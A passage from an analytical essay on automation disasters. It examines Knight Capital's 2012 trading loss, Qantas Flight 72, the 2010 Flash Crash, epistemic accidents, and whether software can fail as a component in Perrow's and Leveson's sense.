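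By the time the unintended trading stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares in another 74 that it did not own and would have to buy back. Its own trading had moved the prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading. Much of the loss came from reversing the trades at worse prices.

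Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, put the loss at $10 million a minute and noted that the total exceeded Knight's revenue of $289 million for the previous quarter. Knight Capital Group's annual report for 2012, *Form 10-K*, later gave the loss as about $457.6 million before tax. Within a week, investors put in $400 million to keep the firm operating (Knight Capital Group, 2012). Knight merged with a rival, GETCO, the following year.

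### The warnings and the missing brakes

The first warning came at 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight had received some orders for the new program that customers wanted to trade early. These were separate from the 212 orders that later caused the losses, but they exposed the same installation mistake. An internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed such messages as alerts, its staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on these.

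Power Peg was supposed to be disabled, so the messages might have reassured a reader who didn't know the router's history. A reader who did might have wondered why any server was still generating messages about a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier.

When the market opened at 9:30, Knight had several safeguards that might have limited the damage. None of them could stop the router.

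| Safeguard | What it did | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on incoming orders | Looked for errors before orders reached the router | The parent orders were correct, and the error arose inside the router |
| Price cap | Kept orders within 9.5% of the best price in the market | It did not cover orders, like these 212, that arrived early for the opening auction |
| Account limit | Set a $2 million maximum for the account that collected unmatched trades | Knight had not linked the account to any automatic stop |
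| Position monitor | Showed staff what the firm had bought and sold | It gave no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind in heavy trading |
| Automatic shutdown | Halted certain strategies when their losses passed a limit | It covered only one of Knight's trading groups |

An automatic stop tied to the account's $2 million limit could have saved Knight much of the loss. Its unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have passed the limit almost immediately. Growth was probably slower at first, when only one server was at fault, but even at a tenth of the average rate the positions would have reached $2 million in eight seconds. A stop at that level might have been impractical, because the account also collected unmatched trades from other sources. But even a $200 million limit would have halted the router in under a minute and a half at the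 average rate. The loss would then have been about $14 million, if it had stayed in proportion to the positions.

A simpler check, which Knight did not have, would have compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. It would have detected an error whenever a parent order for 1,000 shares produced trades for 2,000, whatever the cause.

### The rollback

Senior staff noticed the growing positions as soon as the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from because the account combined trades from several sources. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, they first suspected some experimental trading algorithms and switched those off. Engineers then worked out from the logs that the router was filling orders many times over.

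They then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This was a reasonable thing to try, since the trouble had begun on the first day the new program was in use. Returning to the last working version is a normal response to a bad update, as the web operations engineer John Allspaw points out in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a commentary on the SEC's order.

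But the old version had worked only because nobody was sending it orders with the reused flag. Knight was now sending them, and only the new code handled them properly. When the engineers removed that code from the seven servers, more parent orders activated Power Peg there too. The original fault was on the one server that had never received the new code, but the engineers had looked for it in the new code itself.

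Like the operators who cut back the emergency water at Three Mile Island, Knight's engineers applied a standard remedy to a problem they had misunderstood, and it increased the damage. This is the closest parallel to the operators' mistake in the three cases.

The engineers had much less time than the operators. Each trade was also a contract with somebody else, so Knight could not reverse it on its own. The New York Stock Exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to The Trade, a financial news site. WatersTechnology's *SEC Outlines Tech Roundtable Agenda* reports that the SEC refused to reverse the rest. Knight's trading was therefore tightly coupled, although the wider market had some slack. SEC chairman Mary Schapiro said that recently adopted circuit breakers had halted trading in individual stocks whose prices moved sharply, according to a summary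 of her statement in *SEC* (2012), a notice from the law firm CMS.

Knight's staff could have disconnected the router from the market to stop the fault, then looked for the cause. According to the online account, Knight ended the episode by shutting down its trading at 10:15, and it could have done the same at 9:35.

Disconnecting early would have cost Knight far less than the malfunction did. The firm's revenue in the previous quarter averaged about $4.6 million per trading day, so closing entirely for a day would have cost about as much as half a minute of the malfunction, although some customers might have left for good. Nobody could make this comparison at the time because the monitor was running late and did not show losses against limits. Knight also had no written guidance on when to disconnect a failing system, so its engineers had to weigh a guaranteed interruption to the business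 against a loss of unknown size. Understandably, they kept trying to repair the router while it was running.

### Which precautions were obvious beforehand

The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" of the installation could have revealed the missed server and averted the loss. It made similar points about the emails and about retesting Power Peg in 2005.

Allspaw objects that statements of this kind describe what people did not do, which cannot explain what they did. The technician presumably believed that all the servers had the new code, and investigators trying to prevent a repeat would ask why the technician was confident of that. He also suspects that the SEC judged Knight's precautions by their result. Knight had the same controls on 31 July, when nobody called them inadequate, and people might have thought the firm more prudent if it had lost only $1,000. He adds that no review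 can guarantee that software is safe, and that every outage has warning signs that somebody missed.

The objection is strongest for the emails. The SEC does not report how many similar messages the staff received on an ordinary day. If there were hundreds, ignoring 97 more was no worse than ignoring any other routine notice. The objection is also fairly strong against the complaint about 2005, since few companies would spend time testing a function they had retired, and an error in Power Peg would have appeared to cost nothing at the time. SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology* reports that panelists at the SEC's roundtable, held two months after the loss, agreed that nobody can know for certain how much testing is enough and that firms should decide by considering what an error would cost.

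The double-check is harder to judge. If the script did report success, that report would also have misled a second technician who read it, and only someone who inspected the servers directly would have found the old code. But other groups at Knight already had written procedures for installing software, so the idea predated the accident.

Allspaw's objection is weakest when applied to Knight's lack of an automatic stop. In November 2010, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers with direct market access to have controls that block erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed a preset limit for the whole firm. The rule was fully in force by the end of November 2011, eight months before the loss. JC, a commenter on Allspaw's article, argued that the SEC had prescribed the necessary controls years in advance. Allspaw replied that the rule was far from exact, since it asked for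 "appropriate" thresholds, which ten firms would interpret in ten ways.

That reply would help Knight if it had chosen a threshold that turned out to be too high, but Knight had no firm-wide threshold that could block orders automatically. It clearly knew how to build something similar, because one of its trading groups already had an automatic shutdown.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011. After a weekend disaster recovery exercise, one of its trading desks mistakenly continued to use the exercise's test data to generate prices on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded by limiting the system to market hours, making it stop quoting prices after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to the exercise's checklist. These changes made the same accident less likely but did not address the more general problem that Knight's software could send bad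 orders to the market with nothing to stop it.

Allspaw regards this earlier loss as the sort of sign that investigators can always find once they know what to look for. His case would be stronger if the sign had been an odd log entry or a minor complaint. A firm does not need hindsight to see that losing $7.5 million in one morning is important, or to ask what else could cause such a loss. Knight had also had a related incident in June 2002, when, according to WatersTechnology's *Knight Rises—and Falls*, one of its systems sent out large orders to sell a stock at less than a sixth of its price, which briefly cut the price almost in half.

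### Classifying the loss

Knight's loss began more like a system accident than the other two disasters did. The broken counter and the missed server were unrelated faults from separate pieces of work, seven years apart, and neither would have done much harm alone. The broken counter was harmless as long as nobody used the function it belonged to. If the counter had been working, the missed server would have mishandled some customers' orders and then stopped. The reused flag connected the two faults, much as the gash in Perrow's tanker connected the oil to the engine room.

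Software engineers call hidden faults of this sort dark debt. *Dark debt* (Cook, 2018) describes them as invisible until they cause a failure, because they lie in the interactions between parts and inspecting the parts will not reveal them. Power Peg fits this description only partly. The danger in the reused flag depended on how old and new code interacted, but the broken counter was a defect in a single part, and testing that part would have revealed it.

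Allspaw quotes Nancy Leveson, one of Perrow's critics, who told the SEC's roundtable that in many accidents "each individual component worked exactly the way it was expected to work". This describes MCAS better than it does Knight, where the counter did not work and one server lacked its update.

The interaction was also partly foreseeable. Knight's engineers intended to delete Power Peg so that the flag would not start it, so they knew what the flag would do on a server with the old code. They apparently did not know that Power Peg could no longer stop, or that one server had missed the update. Nobody seems to have put all three facts together, and it would be harsh to say that somebody should have done so.

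But Knight could have guarded against the sequence without predicting all of it. When the SEC (2013) announced the settlement, Daniel Hawke, the head of its Market Abuse Unit, said brokers should ask of each component "what would happen if the component malfunctions". For Knight's router, the obvious answer was that it might send too many orders. Knight never considered the question in its compliance reviews, which mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended.

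The staff's confusion is better evidence for a system accident at Knight than in the Tempe case, where anyone watching the road could have recognized the danger. Knight's engineers were looking directly at the problem and drew the wrong conclusion. But they could have switched the router off without understanding what was wrong, which counts against calling the loss a system accident. So does the lack of any guidance telling them to switch it off, because that was itself a faulty procedure.

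The technician who missed a server made an ordinary mistake, and perhaps so did the engineers who left old code in place. Knight's carelessness as a firm was more serious, because it traded for months without controls that the law required. The SEC called these violations willful, which in securities law means only that a firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule. The chief executive and eight senior employees had signed statements in the belief that Knight complied. There is no sign of the kind of concealment that investigators found at Boeing.

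*Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) comes closer to treating the loss as a normal accident. It draws on 189 interviews with people in the financial markets and argues that automated markets are complex and tightly coupled enough to produce such accidents, including collapses like Knight's and market-wide events like the Flash Crash of 2010. Yet it also recommends that trading firms copy organizations with very good safety records, such as aircraft carriers, partly to avoid collapses like Knight's. If better management could have prevented the collapse, it was not inevitable in Perrow's sense. The paper's argument is more convincing for the market as a whole, where no one firm controls how the parts interact, than for Knight's own router.

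Knight's loss is best classified as a component failure accident that started with an interaction typical of a system accident. Perrow's distinction between an incident and an accident helps explain how it can be both. Even a careful firm might have had the bad luck to combine an old fault, a reused flag and a missed server. With an automatic stop on the router, the result would have been an incident costing perhaps a few million dollars. Instead, it destroyed Knight as an independent company because the firm had left out this safeguard, which the SEC had required and which Knight's own earlier loss had shown it needed.

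## Qantas Flight 72 and the 2010 Flash Crash as comparison cases

The 737 MAX crashes, the Tempe crash and Knight Capital's loss all count as component failure accidents under the four questions. The questions are useful only if they give a different result for some other automation disasters, and they might not, because almost any accident looks preventable in hindsight.

The sudden dive of a Qantas airliner in 2008 and the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010 look like good candidates. They are favorable examples rather than typical ones, so they can show that a different answer is possible but not how common it is.

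### The dive of Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces the upset that followed to a faulty data unit and a flaw in the flight control software.

The aircraft had three of these units, which collect measurements such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack and pass them to other systems. At 12:40 p.m. local time, one unit began sending brief false values, or spikes. Its processor was probably attaching the value of one measurement to the label of another. The unit marked its air data as valid, so other systems accepted the data. The autopilot disconnected within two seconds, and the pilots began receiving false warnings that the aircraft was stalling and that it was flying too fast.

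Two minutes later, the nose dropped abruptly. The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but for about two seconds the aircraft did not respond. The drop threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. While the crew worked through the fault messages, the nose dropped again, less violently. They diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first drop. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

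### How two spikes got past the filter

The flight control computers checked all three units 25 times a second. For most measurements they used the middle value, so one bad unit could not mislead them. That method had a weakness for angle of attack, because one vane was on the left of the fuselage and the other two were close together on the right. If the aircraft slipped sideways through the air, both right-hand vanes could be wrong together and outvote the correct one. Airbus therefore had the computers average the first two vanes, one from each side, and added some protections:

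- If either vane strayed too far from the middle of the three values, the computers ignored the new readings and used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
- If a vane's reading stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- In normal operation, they limited how fast the average could change.

When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers took a fresh average of the two vanes and, for that one sample, neither compared it with the third vane nor limited the change. A single spike did no harm because it was over by then. But if a second spike was present at exactly that moment, the computers accepted it as real.

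Airbus reproduced the first drop in a simulator. The false reading of 50.6 degrees and the true one of 2.3 averaged about 26, and the computers responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall. One protection moved the elevators by 4 degrees and another added 6. The limit on how fast the average could change also slowed its return to the correct value, which prolonged the error. The captain's sidestick had no effect until the average fell below the threshold.

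Spikes could pass the filter only if their timing was almost perfect, and the filter blocked nearly all of them on that flight. In 2006, the same unit had caused false stall warnings for 30 minutes without any reported effect on the aircraft's path. The ATSB knew of three such faults in 128 million hours of operation of these units, and of one resulting dive in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Certification guidance allowed a failure this serious up to once in 10 million hours. The design probably met that requirement, but its record does not prove it, because a standard 95% interval based on a single event includes rates as high as one in 5 million hours.

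### The same false signal in two designs

Flight 72 and the 737 MAX crashes all began with false angle-of-attack data, and the flaws in both designs came from late changes. Airbus started with the filter from its smaller A320, which had no 1.2-second period. During a test flight in December 1991, two vanes on one side were temporarily wrong and outvoted the correct one. Airbus redesigned the filter to fix this, much as Boeing expanded MCAS after test pilots found a handling problem. European regulators told the ATSB that a certifying authority would not usually have looked closely at a change like Airbus's.

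Airbus had considered faulty sensors much more carefully, though. Its safety assessment listed a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract as a possible result of false data, and rated it "hazardous". Airbus aimed for this to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, a stricter target than the rules required. It considered single faults, including spikes and steady drift in the readings, and concluded that none could cause the dive. The only cause it found was two units failing in the same way at once. Airbus also repeated its safety assessment, simulations and tests after the redesign.

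| | A330 filter | MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Vanes used | Two, with a third as a check | One |
| Effect of one vane stuck at a high reading | Computers rejected it after a second | MCAS pushed the nose down |
| What the fault had to look like | Two spikes with precise timing | Any lasting high reading that seemed valid |
| Limits on the response | Each command lasted a few seconds at most, and the computers dropped one protection after the second dive | MCAS could repeat indefinitely |
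| Result | One flight with injuries in 28 million hours | Two crashes and 346 deaths within two years of entering service |

The vane on Ethiopian 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees and stayed wrong. The A330 filter would have handled that easily, because its designers had prepared for lasting errors.

Airbus had also limited the damage a false command could do. Below 500 feet, the stall protection waited two seconds before acting, by which time the computers would have rejected any unit still producing a spike. The other protection worked only at high speed. The ATSB therefore thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed an aircraft.

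### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against losses on shares it owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the company used an automated program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

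Linking sales to volume is usually sensible, because heavy trading tends to mean there are plenty of buyers. But many of the early buyers that afternoon were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very quickly and avoid holding large positions for long. They soon resold the contracts, often to one another. Each resale added to the volume, so the selling program sold faster.

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives their figures for the worst moments. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The program could have responded by selling nine percent of that volume, about 2,400 contracts, which is twelve times as many as the traders had absorbed.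 The index fell another 1.7% in those seconds. Orders to buy the futures shrank from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Some of the selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. The pause gave people and programs time to place new orders, though it did not repair or switch off any firm's program. Time of this kind is slack that a tightly coupled system lacks.

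The pause applied only to the futures, and trouble had already spread to individual shares. Daly's opinion column *The Telltale Trade* describes how share traders pulled back from trading when they saw prices in the two markets diverge. Firms that normally filled small investors' orders themselves began sending some of those orders to the exchanges, which added to the selling. With few genuine bids left, some shares briefly traded for a penny, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades. The stock market had its own circuit breakers for a general collapse, but none triggered, according to a regulators' statement quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report*. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, dropped nearly 1,000 points before recovering most of the loss.

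### What started the fall

In May, the regulators said that activity in one market might have led the others, and they pointed to one firm that had sold without buying between 2:32 and 2:51, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. By October they had concluded that the firm's selling program was the trigger.

CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, objected that the program made up less than 9% of the trading while it ran, and that more than half of its sales came while prices were rising. This is a good argument against blaming the program alone. If its selling was enough to cause a collapse, it is hard to explain why prices recovered while it was still selling.

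In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' home in London, with helping to cause the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud the following year. His orders made the market look weaker than it was, but according to the authorities, shortly before the steepest part of the fall he switched off the program that placed them. He had also used similar methods on many other days without causing a crash.

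Daly attributes the crash to one badly timed trade that could have happened to anyone, and says it "wasn't a systemic issue". The timing surely mattered, but it does not explain how a sale of futures left some shares priced at a penny. In their lessons, reprinted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), the regulators put more weight on how selling programs and trading algorithms can interact to drive buyers away. They also warned that high volume does not always mean that a market has enough buyers. The interaction best explains the size of the fall, whichever trade came first.

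### Answers to the four questions

| Question | Flight 72 | Flash Crash |
|---|---|---|
| What failed, and did the failures arise independently? | A data unit and a software filter, for unrelated reasons | Very little, since most programs worked as intended |
| Was the interaction foreseeable? | Airbus foresaw the dive but not this route to it | The general danger was foreseeable, but probably not the sequence |
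| Could operators understand and stop it in time? | No | No, but an automatic pause stopped the fall in the futures |
| Had anyone done something seriously wrong? | There is no sign of it | Sarao had, though his influence is disputed |

These answers differ from those for the earlier disasters. Nothing in the Flight 72 pilots' training or displays suggested an action that could have prevented the first drop, and none of the messages they had received before it indicated a problem with the flight controls. The ATSB judged their response timely and appropriate. Nothing in Airbus's work resembles Boeing's decision to play down MCAS or Knight's failure to install legally required controls.

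The Flash Crash is the better example of complexity and tight coupling. Knight's router fault was inside one company, which could have examined its own code and shut the router down. On 6 May, each firm knew its own program but not the others, and nobody could test them all together. Perrow's definition requires several failures, which are hard to find here. The closest thing to a failed component is the selling program's disregard for price, which was a poor choice in a nervous market. According to the joint report, the same company had made a sale of this size before, using programs that did consider price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell. The company therefore knew of a safer method, but that knowledge was far from enough to predict what happened at 2:45.

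Both events probably fit the term "system accident" better than any of the three main cases, although Perrow might have called them incidents because the aircraft and the market both survived. They survived partly because designers had limited the damage without knowing what would cause it. Airbus had restricted how the flight computers could respond to false data, and the exchange had installed a trading pause that worked whatever made prices fall.

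### Epistemic accidents

Downer offers another category, the epistemic accident, for accidents that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. In these accidents, engineers rely on a belief that they had good reasons to hold but that turns out to be false. This happens because tests and models always leave out some of the conditions in which a machine will operate.

Downer's main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. In 1988, an 18-foot section of this Boeing 737's roof tore off in flight, killing a flight attendant. Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into small panels with reinforcing straps, so that a tear would stop at a strap and release the air pressure safely. It had pressurized a test section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice as many times as it expected in service, and found no major cracks. But the test section was new, properly bonded and in a dry building, while the Aloha aircraft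 was 19 years old, had flawed bonding and flew in salty air. Tiny cracks formed along a row of rivets, then joined suddenly into one too long for the straps to stop.

A false belief is built into every aircraft of the same design, unlike the chance combination behind a system accident, so an epistemic accident will probably happen again unless somebody corrects the belief. Correcting it can largely remove the danger, whereas engineers learn little new about valves or warning lights from a system accident. Downer also expects epistemic accidents to be more common in innovative systems, where engineers have less experience.

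Downer, in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, explains why the problem grows as designers aim for greater reliability. To make a system ten times as reliable, engineers must account for events ten times as rare, and their tests are more likely to have missed one. Airbus's target was for the dive to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to log that many hours, so no test program could confirm the figure directly. Downer (2024), in *Rational Accidents*, argues that airliners reached their present reliability largely through practices that are hard to transfer to other technologies. The door-plug article describes these practices as mainly studying failures and keeping designs stable for decades.

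Flight 72 fits much of this description. Every A330 and A340 had the same filter, and the data fault appeared on another Qantas A330 less than three months later, though without a dive. With enough flying, the accident would probably have recurred. Airbus used what it learned to correct the filter and, according to the ATSB, to review how the A330, A340, A320 and A380 handled other data from these units.

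Nobody in the 1980s could calculate exactly how an old, corroded fuselage would crack, but Airbus had written the filter's rules itself. An engineer could have found the flaw on paper by asking what would happen if a spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended. Since the computers took 25 readings a second, 50 simulator runs would have covered every gap of up to two seconds between two spikes.

That calculation is easy only for someone who already suspects the spikes. The simulator had several hundred inputs, and Airbus could not test every pattern in all of them. Its engineers knew that spikes occurred, but in their experience a flight had very few, if any. The supplier's analysis of how the data unit might fail had not identified repeated spikes, and the later design manuals and checklists that the ATSB sampled did not specifically mention them. The engineers' belief about how these units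 failed was therefore reasonable but false, as Downer's definition requires. That belief explains why nobody tested the combination that defeated the filter.

"Epistemic accident" therefore describes Flight 72 somewhat better than "system accident" does. Two unrelated faults did combine unexpectedly, as Perrow's theory predicts, but one was a permanent flaw that Airbus could find and remove after a single accident. The Flash Crash is different, because even if one firm had corrected its program, regulators would not have known how the next set of programs would interact.

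Downer admits that companies could use the idea to escape blame, and that there is no simple rule for deciding which accidents qualify, because all accidents look predictable afterward. One reasonable check is whether the engineers looked for evidence against their belief and how they responded to any they found. Airbus had looked for single faults that could cause a dive and found none. Boeing believed that pilots would react to a runaway stabilizer within about four seconds, but one of its test pilots had taken more than ten. Downer does not excuse Boeing either, and attributes the MAX disasters to "avoidable design shortcomings".

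## Whether software can fail as a component

In Perrow's terms, a component failure accident starts when a part fails. A crane cable, for example, may hold its load for years until the metal wears through. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) points out that code does not corrode or suffer from metal fatigue. In principle, a program does the same thing every time it meets exactly the same conditions, so if it does something dangerous on its thousandth day in use, it would have done the same on its first day under those conditions.

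MCAS and Uber's driving software may therefore not have failed at all. If neither did, either some other component failed or Perrow's label does not fit. Whether they failed matters in practice, because engineers who look for a broken part will not find one in software that did what they programmed it to do.

### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who criticized Perrow's reliance on redundancy, thinks the word "failure" does not suit software. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she describes software as the design of a machine without the physical machine, and asks what it could mean for a design to fail. Many fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an accident back to its possible causes, contain a box labeled "Software Fails". She considers that box useless and misleading.

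In one of her examples, a computer in England controlled the flow of catalyst into a chemical reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day, a sensor indicated that a gearbox was low on oil. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water at its low rate. The reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air through a relief valve.

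The low oil had nothing to do with the overheating, and the computer followed its instructions exactly. A more reliable computer would have done the same thing. Leveson holds that most accidents involving software similarly come from flawed requirements, or from unsafe interactions among parts that all work as specified.

Leveson calls such an event a system accident, a term she takes from Perrow but defines differently. Perrow's system accidents involve several failures, but hers need not involve any, and she classes accidents with multiple or cascading failures as component failure accidents. Three Mile Island, which involved a stuck valve and a false signal, might not be a system accident under her definition. She also expects better engineering to prevent system accidents, whereas Perrow considered the ones he described inevitable. "Interaction accident" is a clearer name for her category.

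### The Mars Polar Lander

Leveson also cites the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that was due to land on 3 December 1999. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or they might tip the lander over. The software therefore shut them off at the first signal of contact.

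The sensors also tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. The software probably stored this signal. When it began using the sensor data, 40 meters above the surface, it would have shut off the engines at once, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 50 miles per hour.

Nobody can confirm this, because the spacecraft was not designed to send data while landing. But the review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, had little doubt about the cause. According to Leveson, the lander's components all met their specified requirements and worked exactly as their designers had planned. The board's report, *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* (2000), however, states that the software "did not behave in the manner intended".

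Both accounts can be right, although they seem to conflict. According to Dr. Dobb's, engineers knew about the false signals and required the software to ignore them, but the requirement did not describe the signals specifically, so the programmers did not allow for them properly. The software met its written requirements but did not do what the people who understood the sensors wanted. This is a requirements error, a fault in what people told the software to do rather than in how the code does it.

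The engineers had several chances to discover the error. More than 50 senior specialists reviewed the landing in advance, and their list of possible failures included a false touchdown signal. They had no concerns after Lockheed Martin, which built the lander, described the software and its testing to them. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) adds that no test plan called for checking whether the software could handle brief false signals. After a test of the legs, engineers corrected the sensors' wiring but did not repeat the full test.

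The loss is a system accident in Leveson's sense, because every part may have met its specification. It is probably not one in Perrow's sense, because people had foreseen the dangerous interaction and wrongly believed they had dealt with it.

### Why a fixed fault can appear at random

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, classifies software faults as systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design or similar work and recur whenever the same conditions do. It separates these from random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay.

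Some engineers conclude that probability should not be used to judge software. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who analyzes accidents, noted in 1999 that general reliability engineers liked to say that software has a reliability of either 1 or 0. Many software specialists were astonished when they first heard this.

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains why one can estimate how often a program will fail even though each failure has a fixed cause. A given input will always trigger the same fault, but nobody knows when that input will next arrive. Similarly, a pothole stays in one place and cars hit it at irregular times, but one can still estimate how many will hit it in a month.

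In IBM data that Littlewood cites, about a third of the faults in each product were so rare that one machine would encounter each of them only once in about 5,000 years. Ten thousand machines would together encounter each such fault about twice a year. Testing becomes less productive as it goes on, because it tends to reveal the common faults first. In one command and control system, the average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 seconds only after total testing time had grown nearly twelvefold.

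A deterministic program can still be unpredictable in practice. *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software* (Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a pseudo-random number generator. It always returns the same number for the same prompt, but nobody can feasibly work out that number without running the program.

MCAS fits Littlewood's account well. It always responded the same way to a high angle-of-attack reading that seemed valid, but the vanes that supply those readings break at irregular times. The FAA's estimate of about 15 more crashes was a statistical prediction about an unchanging design error.

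### What testing can establish

Daniels and Tudor accept that triggering inputs arrive unpredictably, but they doubt that the usual statistics apply. Many reliability models treat running a program like tossing a coin, with the same chance of failure each time (a Bernoulli process). But most programs store information from one run to the next, so their chance of failure can change. A program that gives a wrong answer when its counter returns to zero after 65,535 would work 65,535 times and then fail. A program that cannot handle 29 February, if started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours before failing on the next leap day.

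Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the leap-day case a textbook mistake. If a program's behavior depends on the date, testers must try a proper sample of dates. Other models can handle stored information and a changing chance of failure. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, similarly objects that the examples don't meet the conditions of the model they are supposed to refute.

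This is a good defense of the mathematics, but in practice testers can sample dates properly only if they already suspect that the date matters. Littlewood's paper also warns that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, so Knight's seven years without trouble from the broken counter provided almost no evidence of how the router would handle the new orders.

Both sides agree that testing cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that airliners need. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system with rate λ would have only a 5% chance of completing it, which gives T ≈ 3/λ. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, they would need three billion hours, the figure in IEC 61508 for its strictest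 level. Daniels and Tudor add that after any change to the software, testers generally must start counting hours again from zero.

Testing can verify more modest targets. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, a target set this low partly because the plant had a separate backup. By the same formula, about 3,000 realistic demands without a failure are enough for 95% confidence that the software meets this target. Littlewood and Strigini report that testing eventually showed that it did.

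Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 laps of the Tempe route. Even if the software had completed every lap without help and had never changed, Uber could have been 95% confident only that the software caused less than one death per 17,000 laps or so. The actual laps were much weaker evidence because operators could intervene and Uber was still developing the software.

For aircraft, Daniels and Tudor would rely on the industry's software standard, DO-178C, which sets rules for development and testing but does not assign failure rates. They write that in nearly 30 years under this standard and its predecessor, no airliner in passenger service had been destroyed because its software failed to meet its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini answer that this is itself a statistical argument, and a loose one, because it does not show that the standard produced the good record. They are right, although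 the record is still impressive. The record also does not show whether the requirements were safe.

### The specification as a part

Daniels and Tudor regard requirements as the weak point in aviation software and cite the MAX as one example. MCAS met its requirements, but those requirements led it to trim the nose fully down after a sensor failed.

Another example is an Airbus A320 that landed in bad weather at Warsaw in 1993. Its software would not deploy the main braking devices until sensors showed enough weight on the landing gear, which took nine seconds. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank. Yet the rule had a good purpose, because reversing an engine's thrust in flight can be fatal. A Boeing 767 had crashed in Thailand two years earlier after an engine's thrust reversed in flight, and Ladkin's 1999 report suggests that a similar rule would have helped.

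The report calls such a feature an infelicity rather than an error because it helps in some situations and does harm in others. That description fits MCAS's ability to keep trimming against a pilot's pull, which was useful near a real stall, but not its reliance on one vane, which had no safety benefit.

Ladkin also argues that a specification is literally part of the system. Suppose a system causes harm even though every machine, program and person in it did what the specification required. Counting the specification as a part lets us say which part was at fault, rather than concluding that the system failed without any of its parts failing.

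Ladkin argues that "the specification failed" need not become an excuse whenever engineers cannot find a broken part, because people can check a specification separately. If an aircraft's spoilers stay down when the specification requires them to rise, the specification is not to blame, and the engineers have overlooked some other part.

Whether a failure counts as a component failure or an interaction failure also depends on how people divide up the system. Suppose two flight computers, neither of them broken, are each waiting for a message from the other, so neither ever acts. Two engineers could agree that this is what happened and still classify it differently. One who lists only the computers as parts will call it an interaction failure, while one who also lists the connection between them can call it a component failure.

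### Four kinds of fault in the three disasters

It is more informative to ask what kind of fault each disaster involved than whether its software "failed".

| Kind of fault | 737 MAX | Uber test car | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code fault | None known in MCAS | None reported | Power Peg's counter did not work |
| Requirements error | MCAS relied on one vane and could repeat its commands | No provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk | The reused flag was safe only if every server had the new code |
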